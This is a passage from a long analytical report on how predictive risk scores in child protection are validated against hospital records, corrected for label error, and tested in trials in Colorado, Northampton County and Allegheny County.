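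Lin breaks these results down by cause in *Greater rates of mortality linked to infants at risk for maltreatment*. Deaths from inflicted injury, accidental deaths and sudden unexpected infant deaths were each eight to ten times as common in the top 10%. The intervals are wide, from about 4 to 23 for deaths from inflicted injury. Hospital stays for injuries related to maltreatment were 9.6 times as common, broken long bones 2.6 times and potentially preventable admissions 1.6 times. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), half of the children who died of injuries had been in the top 10% at birth.

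The design avoids several weaknesses of the Allegheny studies. The score came before the injuries, and nobody acted on it because New Zealand never put the model into use. The study also excluded children whose families were in a home visiting programme. But sudden infant deaths and accidents were almost as concentrated among high scorers as inflicted injuries were. The score may therefore reflect general hardship, such as unsafe housing or a parent's addiction, more than abuse. That is still useful if the agency offers practical support to parents of newborns, but it is a weaker reason to open an investigation. The label was also a confirmed finding instead of a placement, so the study supports the general approach more than Allegheny's choice of label.

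In San Diego, Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues (2021) linked a statewide child protection score to hospital records. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that the score had a "strong association" with maltreatment-related injuries and no relationship with other medical visits. All other visits are a better negative control than cancer alone because they include routine care, which depends on whether a family can get to a hospital and chooses to go. The hospital, Rady Children's, is also unusually suitable because its records would miss few serious injuries. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Infant Maltreatment* (Rebbe, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is the region's only children's trauma centre and admits most local children who need a hospital bed.

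Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein led the development of Allegheny's tool, and at least one of them co-wrote each of these validations. Although the hospital records are independent of the agencies, the validations were therefore not independent tests of the scores. Developers should test their own work, and their involvement does not make the findings wrong, but a replication by a team with no stake in the result would be valuable.

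### How independent a hospital record is

A diagnosis of abuse depends on a doctor's judgment about what caused an injury, such as a broken arm. In the Rady data, 554 visits by infants had a diagnosis that indicated maltreatment, and doctors had coded about half of these as suspected rather than confirmed. Doctors also miss cases. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, cite estimates that 20% to 50% of children killed by maltreatment had an earlier medical visit at which signs of it were present but nobody diagnosed or reported it.

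A doctor's judgement may also vary with the family's race or income. Healio's *Poverty associated with increased likelihood of CPS report, study finds* (2022) describes a study in which children of Native American mothers were more likely to get a specific diagnosis of maltreatment. BlackDoctor's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* reports that Black children were over-represented among injured children in whom doctors suspected abuse. The odds ratio was 1.75, and it fell to 1.10 after adjustment for socioeconomic factors and the type of hospital.

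A bias of this size could not produce a tenfold difference between high and low scorers, but it could distort a comparison by race. Suppose that abuse injuries affect 2% of high scorers and 1% of low scorers in every group, and that doctors wrongly diagnose abuse in another 1% of Black children whatever their score. The recorded rates for Black children become 3% and 2%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The score would appear to work less well for Black children even though it worked equally well for everyone. This could partly explain the lower odds ratios for Black children in Allegheny County, but the same gap appears for injuries of any kind, whose diagnosis depends much less on a doctor's suspicions.

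Access to care affects the records too. An injured child appears uninjured if the parents go to another hospital, or stay at home because they fear a report. Allegheny County had an advantage because most local children use one hospital, whatever their insurance. In many places, the easiest medical records to obtain are Medicaid claims, which cannot show whether a score misses harm in better-off families.

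Injuries also reveal little about neglect, the subject of most calls that Allegheny's tool scores. A child who is hungry, unsupervised or left without medicine may never have an injury. According to Rebbe and colleagues, the older diagnosis codes, which the Allegheny studies used, had no specific code for neglect, and doctors may be slow to adopt the new one. The Allegheny list did include accidents due to abandonment or neglect, but only 13 children had one. Their average score in the two years before the accident was high, at 17.2. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70% of children diagnosed with maltreatment had no earlier injury on record.

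### Passing the test does not make placement the best label

A score trained to predict placement can identify injured children even if a score trained on another label would identify more. Poverty, addiction and violence at home probably raise the risk of injury, placement and re-referral, so models trained on any of these outcomes might pass the same check. The finding that re-referral scores added nothing to placement scores is some evidence for using placement as the label, but the comparison covered only those two labels.

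A later study from Allegheny County comes closer to comparing methods directly. The county's Hello Baby programme offers support to families of newborns, and its score predicts removal before the third birthday. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) tested the score on 52,520 births. Children in the top 5% of scores were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment (interval 3.4 to 9.0). When they instead picked about 5% of families by the mother's age, or at random from families on Medicaid, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.3.

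This is good evidence that the score beats simple rules, though choosing poor families at random is a weak comparison. The top 5% accounted for 54% of removals but only about 23% of deaths and near-deaths, as implied by the ratio of 5.5. A large share of the most serious harm therefore falls outside the group that gets the most intensive help. The two outcomes also overlap, since a court is likely to remove a child who has nearly died from abuse. The model was also trained on most of the births in the check, so some of those near-deaths may have influenced the score through the label.

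None of these studies trained models on several labels and compared how closely their scores were related to deaths. The developers of version 2 compared four ways of fitting a placement model. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC for placement of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the method they chose, but the two did not differ significantly in how closely their scores were related to later deaths and near-deaths. Deaths and near-deaths can show that a score has some relation to harm, but a single county has too few of them to show which of two reasonable models is better.

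### A protocol for agencies

An agency should look for several outside records, because each has a different weakness.

| Outside record | Why it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and near-deaths | Officials rarely miss them | Very rare, and officials must judge the cause |
| Fractures and other serious injuries, whatever the cause | No one has to diagnose abuse | Many are ordinary accidents |
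| Injuries coded as abuse | Closest to physical abuse | Doctors' suspicions may vary by race or income |
| Burns, poisonings and unexplained weight loss | Capture some neglect | Many have innocent causes |
| Cancer and appendicitis | Negative controls | Do not reveal bias in diagnosing abuse |

If high scorers have more deaths and more serious injuries of every kind, as well as more diagnoses of abuse, bias in diagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Appendicitis is useful to check alongside cancer because it is more common and brings families to an ordinary emergency department.

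Before anyone links the records, the agency should specify in writing the version of the score, the cut-off, the comparison group, the diagnosis codes and the length of follow-up. The gap between 1.46 and 10 in Allegheny County shows how much these choices can change the result. The main comparison should be between the people the agency would act on and everyone else, using a score from before the injury and counting each child once. The Colorado trial in *Better Together?* is a good model. Its researchers specified in advance a harm index of six hospital outcomes, including injuries, preventable emergency visits and visits related to substance abuse. They weighted the outcomes equally so that common ones would not outweigh rare ones. They also began counting 30 days after the case entered the trial, because an investigation can lead to treatment for an old condition.

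The agency should report results by race, income and age, with infants as a separate group because they are the most likely to suffer serious injury. For each group, it should publish the injury rate at each level of the score, the share of children whose records could be matched, and the result for the negative control. If the control fails in one group, as it did for non-Black children in Allegheny County, the agency should check for repeated cases and matching errors, then repeat the test on new data before drawing conclusions about that group.

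To compare labels, a developer trains one model for each label on the same children with the same inputs. Each model then flags the same number of children from families outside the training data, and the developer counts how many later injuries and deaths occurred among the children each model flagged. No model should train on the injury and death records, because that would give it an unfair advantage.

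The small number of deaths and near-deaths limits how well this check can compare labels. In the Hello Baby data, the top 5% contained about 21 of the 93 deaths and near-deaths. If a model trained on another label had placed 27 there, the difference could easily be chance. To get more events, several counties could pool their results, or an agency could use serious injuries, which are far more common, as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary check. If the models still perform about equally, the agency can reasonably choose between the labels by how many families each model would wrongly flag, and in which groups.

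## Statistical tests and bounds when the harm is never recorded

An agency that cannot link its scores to hospital records can still test its label with the data it has. Psychologists have a similar problem because they cannot observe depression or intelligence directly, so they check whether a measure has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. A depression questionnaire has convergent validity if its results agree with other measures of depression. It has discriminant validity if it tracks depression more closely than it tracks, for example, anxiety, which often accompanies depression but may need different treatment.

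A preventive risk score needs both convergent and discriminant validity. A score built to predict child removal that also predicts injuries has some convergent validity, but it could still mainly measure how poor a family is or how often officials see it.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston designed a test of discriminant validity that needs no record of the harm. It applies to a finished score and has five steps.

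1. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are recorded outcomes that reasonably reflect the harm, and an impermissible proxy, which is something the score should not be predicting.
2. The analyst recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, by fitting a curve that converts the score into a probability of that outcome. This step, called Platt scaling, uses cases kept apart from the rest of the test.
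3. For each person and each outcome, the analyst calculates a loss, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not).
4. The analyst subtracts each person's loss on the permissible proxy from their loss on the impermissible one. The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero or less, which would mean that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well.
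5. If the data would be very unlikely under the null hypothesis, the verdict is "discriminant" and the score passes. Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant", which is inconclusive, because the score may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

When there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the score's losses on all the proxies within each person's record and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worst. Because this version uses the average rank, a score can pass even if it predicts one permissible proxy worse than the impermissible one.

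Coston tried the test on a model that uses law students' entrance test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students, against the 25% expected if the outcomes were interchangeable. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to conceal race also failed. Without recalibration, both versions would have passed.

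Coston's second example shows the limits of what a test result can establish. It uses COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. She used re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy, and being under 25 and being Black as impermissible ones. The score did not pass for either. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that corrects for running two tests. Even a pass would have shown only that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on who offends. The data also exclude defendants whom judges kept in jail, although courts would use the score for them too.

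### Testing a removal score against use of public benefits

A county could test whether its removal score mainly measures poverty by using court removal as the permissible proxy and the family's use of public benefits as the impermissible one. Poverty may raise the risk of harm, so even a valid score will predict benefits use to some extent. The test allows for this because it only compares how well the score predicts each outcome.

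The county would still have to interpret the result carefully, because removals are much rarer than benefits use. In this extreme example, the score divides the families into two equal groups.

| Outcome | High scorers | Low scorers | Average squared loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court removal | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Use of public benefits | 85% | 15% | 0.128 |

With enough cases, the score passes the test even though it contains a great deal of information about benefits and none about removal. Removal is rare, so predicting 10% for everyone gives a low loss. Coston recalibrates partly to keep differences in the outcomes' base rates from affecting the comparison, but recalibration does not fully prevent this.

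The county can also compare each loss with the loss from predicting the average for everyone. The score does not reduce the loss for removal, but it reduces the loss for benefits by 49%, from 0.25 to 0.128. This difference reveals the problem. The AUC would reveal it too, because it does not depend on how common an outcome is.

The same weakness affects the law school result. The data record 93% of the students as white, so even a score with no information about race would have failed. The AUCs are better evidence. They were 0.89 for race and 0.63 to 0.76 for the permissible proxies, which suggests that the worry about the original model is justified. The version trained to conceal race also failed, but that result is less convincing because the model's correlation with race was 0.10, lower than its correlations with the three permissible proxies (0.14 to 0.21).

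With this addition, the test can rule out that a score predicts a particular wrong target better than a particular right one. It cannot detect a wrong target that nobody thought to include or show that the permissible proxy reflects the harm.

### Correcting for error rates

If an agency knows the detection rate d and the false-recording rate f, it can recover the rate of harm with the formula from the first section:

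P(harm | x) = (P(label | x) − f) / (d − f)

For the two groups in that section's example, this gives

- Group A: (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02) = 10%
- Group B: (0.0685 − 0.01) / (0.4 − 0.01) = 15%

which are the true rates. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents packages for the statistical language R that fit regressions to misclassified outcomes. The correction changes the order of the scores only between groups whose error rates differ.

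An agency rarely knows the rates exactly, but it can try a range of plausible values. The table shows the estimated harm rate in Group B under different assumptions, given its label rate of 6.85%.

| Detection rate in Group B | No false recordings | f = 1% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22.8% | 20.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.4 | 17.1% | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.7% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 11.4% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
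| 0.8 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

If Group A's rate is 10%, Group B ranks higher in nine of the 15 cases. Small changes in f matter because most families suffer no harm, so even a low rate of false recording produces many false labels. At a detection rate of 0.4, raising f from 1% to 3% cuts the estimate from 15% to 10.4%.

Group A's rates are uncertain too. If its d is between 0.7 and 0.9 and its f is between 1% and 3%, its harm rate is between 7.8% and 12.8%. If Group B's d is between 0.3 and 0.6 and its f is at most 2%, its harm rate is between 8.4% and 22.8%. These ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher rate. Suppose better evidence narrows Group A's d to 0.75–0.85 and its f to 1–2%, and Group B's d to 0.3–0.45 and its f to at most 1%. Group A's harm rate is then between 9.4% and 11.9% and Group B's is between 13.3% and 22.8%, so Group B's rate is higher for any values of d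 and f within these limits.

Sometimes the agency needs to know only the ratio of the two groups' detection rates. If false recordings are negligible, Group B suffers more harm than Group A whenever its detection rate is less than 70% of Group A's (6.85 / 9.8). People who know the local services may be able to judge whether the ratio is that low without knowing either rate.

Auditors can use the same approach to test claims about fairness. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied how much error they assumed in using arrests to measure offending. Even small differences in that error between groups could cast doubt on conclusions about whether a score was biased.

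Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) generalised the method in *The Fragility of Fairness*. An auditor states how wrong the label might be, and software finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. An outside auditor can do this with only each person's group, label and predicted outcome, without seeing the model or its inputs. In tests on 14 standard datasets, realistic errors could make the ranges too wide to be useful. The most robust measure compared the share of each group that the model flagged, while the most fragile compared how often its predictions came true.

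The damage from label errors also varies between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that changed positive labels to negative ones in a disadvantaged group and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy among people with the outcome and people without it. Changing a fifth of these labels made almost no difference. Changing all of them lowered balanced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.55 in the COMPAS data, but only from 0.84 to 0.81 in another set of crime data.

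This kind of sensitivity analysis needs defensible limits on d and f. It can rule out a ranking that no values within those limits would produce, but it cannot show that the limits are correct.

### Where estimates of the error rates could come from

The most direct source is a sample of cases checked by hand. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns labels assigned by AI models, explains why false positives are easier to measure than misses. In Group A, only 980 of the 10,000 families have the label, and 180 of those labels are wrong, so a check of 200 labelled families would find many errors. The 200 harmed families without the label are spread among 9,020 unlabelled families. A random check of 500 unlabelled families would find about 11 of them, leaving d anywhere between roughly 0.7 and 0.9.

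For child maltreatment, checking unlabelled families would also require interviews, because any harm is missing from their files. An anonymous survey is less intrusive, but some people will still not disclose harm.

The sample must also resemble the cases the agency scores. If errors are more common among high-risk cases, error rates estimated from a convenience sample will make the correction wrong. Estimating a small f precisely also takes many confirmed negatives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same label formula to online content.

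Guerdan and colleagues describe three facts, which they call anchors, that an agency might know from other sources:

- If some kind of case has no risk of harm, its label rate equals f.
- If some kind of case is certain to suffer harm, its label rate equals d.
- If a survey gives the overall harm rate, it ties d and f together.

Any two of these determine both d, the share of harmed families who are labelled, and the share of unharmed families who are labelled. Suppose 6.85% of Group B is labelled, its safest families have a label rate of 1%, and a survey finds that 15% of the group suffers the harm. If 1% is the label rate for all unharmed families in the group, then 6.85% = 15% · d + 85% · 1%, so d is 0.4. The survey alone would be enough to rank the two groups, but the correction also gives estimates for different kinds of family within them.

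Assuming that some cases are certain to suffer harm is risky. In the health data that Guerdan and colleagues used, the highest estimated risk was about 85%, and treating it as 100% badly distorted the results. If d were really 0.8 and f 0.02, this mistake would give an estimate of about 0.68 for d. Combining a no-risk group with a known overall rate worked well in the same data, and it suits preventive scores better because hardly any family is certain to suffer harm.

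*Scaling the Queue* describes how Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used duplicate complaints to city governments to estimate how readily residents report problems. Once someone has reported an incident, analysts know that it exists, so they can estimate the local reporting rate from how quickly further reports arrive. In over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 from Chicago, reporting speed differed substantially with neighbourhoods' social and economic conditions. The method would suit a child protection hotline less well, because an injury at home may have only one witness and the agency's response to the first call can affect whether anyone calls again. Agostini, Pierson and Garg instead combined many biased reports with a few unbiased government inspections. An agency could collect similar unbiased data through random visits.

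Death rates can help reveal falsely recorded diagnoses. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) uses mortality to estimate how many diagnoses US insurers misreport to get higher payments. Suppose a disease normally raises the death rate by ten percentage points, but the death rate among people with a recorded diagnosis is only eight points higher than among similar people without one. If nothing else explains the shortfall, about a fifth of the diagnoses are probably false. The researchers compared their estimates with those for diagnoses that do not affect payment, which insurers have less reason to invent.

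Some labels, such as a confirmed finding of maltreatment, are one person's judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in such labels into the difficulty of the case, the lasting tendencies of the person judging it, and temporary lapses, for example from tiredness. If several investigators judged the same cases, the method could identify which were unusually strict or lenient, but it could not by itself reveal a bias they all shared.

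### When help changes both the harm and the record

Help can affect whether harm is detected as well as whether it occurs, so Guerdan and colleagues use separate error rates for each decision. Suppose an agency helps a randomly chosen half of 2,000 families with identical records.

| | Not helped | Helped | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm rate | 30% | 10% | 20% |
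| Detection rate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False-recording rate | 1% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Label rate | 12.7% | 9.8% | 11.25% |

The agency wants the risk without help, which is 30%. Training only on families who got no help corrects for past decisions but not for measurement error, and gives 12.7%. Correcting the overall label rate for measurement error gives 20%, because that rate includes both helped and unhelped families. Doing both gives (0.127 − 0.01) / (0.4 − 0.01) = 30%.

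To do this for individual scores, Guerdan and colleagues adjust the penalties for wrong predictions during training so that label errors cancel out on average. They also weight the untreated cases, as in the earlier correction for past treatment. They tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases. Among untreated people, the label missed 40% of the harm and had no false positives.

| What the model corrected for | Accuracy in predicting untreated harm |
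|---|---|
| Neither problem | 54% |
| Past treatment only | 51% |
| Measurement error only (trained on true outcomes) | 62% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Both, with known error rates | 74% |

A model trained on the true untreated outcomes reached 77% accuracy. Correcting both problems was not always best. When the label missed 20% of the harm and falsely recorded harm in 20% of unharmed cases, correcting only for past treatment was slightly more accurate, at 75%. Equal error rates in both directions do not change which cases have a label probability above one half.

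The method can remove errors only if the agency has the correct error rates for each decision, and it provides no way to check those rates. It also relies on the ignorability and overlap assumptions already described. In its basic form, it assumes that everyone who received the same decision has the same error rates, so an agency with groups like A and B would have to estimate the rates separately for each group.

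### When defensible labels select different people

When an agency can't tell which of several reasonable labels is closest to the harm, it can still find out how much the choice matters. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, did this with a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. They trained separate models to predict total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions, then considered every weighting of the three predictions.

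Nearly 5% of patients qualified for the programme under some weights but not others. When the researchers kept one label and varied the model, allowing slightly less accurate versions, the figure was about 1% to 2%. The paper defines the larger figure as a share of all patients and the smaller ones as shares of those selected, so the real difference may be greater.

Five per cent is a lot when a programme has few places, because most patients are far from the cut-off whichever label the developer uses. The disagreement mattered less for larger programmes. When the programme took the top 10%, more than half of the selected patients were the same under every weighting. An agency could give these patients priority and ask staff to closely review those whose place depends on the label.

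Developers can combine several labels instead of choosing one. They can predict each outcome separately and add up the predictions, as the first version of the Allegheny Housing Assessment did, or add up the outcomes and predict the total. With ordinary linear regression, the two methods give the same ranking.

A combined score doesn't show why someone scored high. Suppose one person has a 40% chance of a jail booking and a 10% chance of a psychiatric stay, while another has the reverse. With equal weights, they get the same score, although they probably need different help. If police make arrests more readily in the first person's neighbourhood, that person's score is inflated, and the total doesn't show that either. Publishing the separate predictions alongside the total would solve much of this.

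An outcome's influence depends on the scale of its predictions as well as its weight. Adding raw probabilities usually gives common outcomes more influence, whereas putting every prediction on the same scale gives rare outcomes equal influence. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that this choice affects the results.

They also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found a mix of 5% total cost and 95% chronic conditions. The combined score still captured a reasonable share of each outcome. Choosing weights this way is useful if an agency has already decided that all the labels are equally defensible. However, the racial make-up of the selected group does not show which label is closest to illness.

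Comparing labels requires several outcomes for the same people. It can show that a particular person's place doesn't depend on which of those labels is used, but not that the place is correct, because the labels may share the same fault. For example, all three of these labels would miss someone who never sees a doctor.

### Why more predictors can make a score worse

A developer who has chosen a label still has to choose the inputs. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found, an input can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the harm. Their proof implies a simple way to work out when this happens. Let m be the amount by which adding an input moves a person's score, and let Y be 1 if the person suffers the harm and 0 if not. Adding the input changes the average squared error in predicting the harm by

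E[m²] − 2 · E[m · Y]

The first term is positive whenever the input changes any score. The input therefore reduces the error only if people whose scores it raises suffer sufficiently more harm than people whose scores it lowers.

Suppose a set of families with otherwise identical records all score 10%. A new input raises half of them to 15% and lowers the other half to 5%, which matches their actual chances of removal. If their true harm rates are 11% and 9%, the new scores put the two halves in the right order but are further from the harm rates than the old scores were. If the harm rates are 9% and 11%, the order is wrong too. An agency that only ranks families should worry most about inputs that put them in the wrong order of harm. An agency that uses a fixed cut-off should also worry about inputs that exaggerate a small difference. Such inputs can also distort a ranking, by moving families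 too far relative to those with different records.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the synthetic Obermeyer data. They compared two models that predicted medical costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details such as age and race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients. This is good evidence that using past spending as an input can make a score worse at finding illness, although the test counted only recorded diseases.

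The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests to predict re-arrest with and without an indicator for heavily policed districts, then simulated true offending under different assumptions. Including the indicator worked better only if people arrested in those districts were sufficiently more likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. A simulation like this can justify excluding an input that makes results worse under every plausible assumption, but it cannot show which assumption is true.

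Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small group if measuring it for everyone would be too expensive. About 1,000 careful interviews would be too few to train a detailed score, but they could help test an input. If the input raised the scores of half the families and lowered the scores of the rest, the interviews could show whether harm was more common in the first half, as long as the difference was at least about five percentage points.

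## What trials and impact studies found

Whether a score improves decisions does not depend only on the quality of the label it was trained on. To measure a score's effect, researchers compare what happens to people when staff have the score with what happens when they don't. They must also choose which outcome to compare. Most studies of child protection scores have counted later reports, investigations or removals, all of which a score can change without making any child safer.

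### A removal score judged by hospital visits

The best evidence that a proxy-trained score can reduce harm comes from Colorado, where the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial described in *Better Together?*. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a large county met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 only for randomly selected families. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports, and families reported again stayed in the same group.

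The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Its developers, who also built Allegheny County's tool, trained it on about 500,000 older records from across the state. Its AUC was 0.76. It used the family's history with the agency but not the new allegation, which the team heard in full before anyone looked up the score. Teams could ignore the score, though they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they had it. Investigators did not have access to it.

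Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. The table shows visits starting 30 days after a child entered the trial. The intervals come from the trial's standard errors.

| Type of hospital visit | Per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
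| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

All six estimates point to less harm, but every interval includes zero. The estimates are not independent, because one visit can count in several rows. The main result is the harm index, which puts the six outcomes on the same scale and averages them. It was 0.050 standard deviations lower when teams had the score (interval 0.001 to 0.099, p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the other children.

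An earlier version of the paper estimated a 29% fall in injuries. Both figures are well inside the interval, so the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

The most striking difference was in the share of children with the worst records, those in the top 1% of the harm index across the whole trial. That share was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it, or around 20 fewer children. Grimon and Mills did not plan this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the result for the overall index.

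The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, listed hospital-treated injuries from the start, along with dozens of other outcomes. The researchers added a detailed list of hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the records arrived. They did not specify how to combine these measures into an index. Equal weighting is the obvious choice, and most alternatives gave similar results, but counting each harm-related visit once gave a p-value of 0.10. Based on this trial, the score probably reduced harm, but a second trial with hospital records would add far more confidence than further analysis of this one.

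If the researchers had relied instead on repeat reports in agency records, they would have concluded that the score had no clear benefit. Repeat reports fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, but chance could explain either change. Removals did not change detectably, but the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in them, so that result means little compared with the one for repeat reports.

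Families avoiding hospitals could also explain the result, but neither total visits nor low-priority visits fell significantly. Low-priority visits would probably have fallen if parents had become afraid to seek care. Hospital records miss most neglect, so the trial shows little about it.

### The same number of investigations, for different children

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores.

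Grimon and Mills tested this by tracking later harm among the children whom teams screened out. The groups were equally at risk to begin with, so if screened-out children in one group later suffered less harm, that suggests its teams had screened out safer children. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.060 standard deviations lower when teams had the score (interval from 0.125 lower to 0.005 higher). Among screened-out children with the top score of 20, the index was almost 0.6 above average when teams could not see the score and about 0.1 above average when they could. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

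These estimates are consistent only if investigations greatly reduce harm. About 70% of children were screened out. If they were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the investigated children must have started out about 0.14 standard deviations more at risk, because the two study groups had the same average risk. For total harm to fall by 0.05 standard deviations, investigations and the help that followed would have to offset slightly more than that extra risk. This could happen if teams picked the children whom a visit would help most. Otherwise, the true reduction in harm is probably smaller than the headline estimate.

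With the score, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their meeting notes. The increase was similar for words that placed events in time, such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm was among complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

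They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favour the score, children would have fared no better than when teams used it at their discretion. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did.

The findings on race are less certain. Without the score, Black children with below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk, and with the score this gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in the harm index between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50% to 80%, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported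 a highly significant result for these gaps, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how a statistics package handled the test.

### Fewer referrals in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The researchers randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw the usual records for all referrals and a risk score for only one group. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

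The score probably predicts placement outside the home. The county originally planned to predict the long-term likelihood of any future involvement with child welfare, according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*. When officials later demonstrated the software to the county council, it predicted placement within a year, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*. A "very low" rating meant about a 1% chance of placement and a "very high" rating about 38%.

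In Northampton, unlike in Colorado, staff did more for high-scoring children. The increase in placements does not show that the score was right, because seeing a high placement score may have made supervisors more willing to support a placement. Later referrals are a better measure of whether the staff's response helped, but they can fall simply because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report.

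The size of the increase in placements limits how much of the fall in repeat referrals it can explain. Suppose access to the score raises the share of children placed outside the home from 10% to 13% and lowers the share referred again from 40% to 35%. If no child avoids placement because of the score, the extra placements can explain at most three points of the five-point fall. The rest must have another cause, such as better services or a change in who reports families. If placements instead rose by six points, they could explain the whole fall.

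An earlier study, *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Baron and Gross, 2020), makes it less likely that absence from home is the full explanation. It compared Michigan children whose investigators differed in how readily they recommended foster care. Placement improved children's safety and education, and the gains emerged after the children had left care, when most were back with their parents. The school results are especially useful evidence because they do not depend on anyone calling a hotline. But Michigan's investigators had no score like Northampton's, and the Northampton children whose placement depended on the score may differ from those in the Michigan study.

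Services could also lower referrals without reducing harm. A teacher who knows that a caseworker visits a family every week may tell the caseworker about a worry instead of calling the hotline. Or services could raise referrals, because the caseworker is one more person who might notice a problem. The fall in referrals is encouraging, but comparing hospital injuries in the two groups, as the Colorado researchers did, would be a much better test of whether children were safer.

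### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Nobody randomised access to Allegheny County's tool, so researchers have to compare decisions before and after its introduction in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, made this comparison using 79,725 reports that staff were free to screen out. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development.

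Before staff began using the tool, they investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. Afterward, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months, which had been 3.7 points, narrowed by 1.9 points.

Other changes at the time, such as new training or a shift in the drugs parents were using, could have narrowed the gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also looked at abuse reports, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Comparing how the racial gap changed for the two kinds of report, they estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in removals by 1.7 points, or 48%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 points to essentially zero, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

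The narrowing came mostly from fewer removals of Black children. In the unadjusted figures for 2015 to 2019, the removal rate after reports that staff could screen out fell by about 1.4 points for Black families and rose by about 0.5 points for White families. The fall for Black families is an improvement if the children who stayed at home were safe there, but removal figures don't measure their safety.

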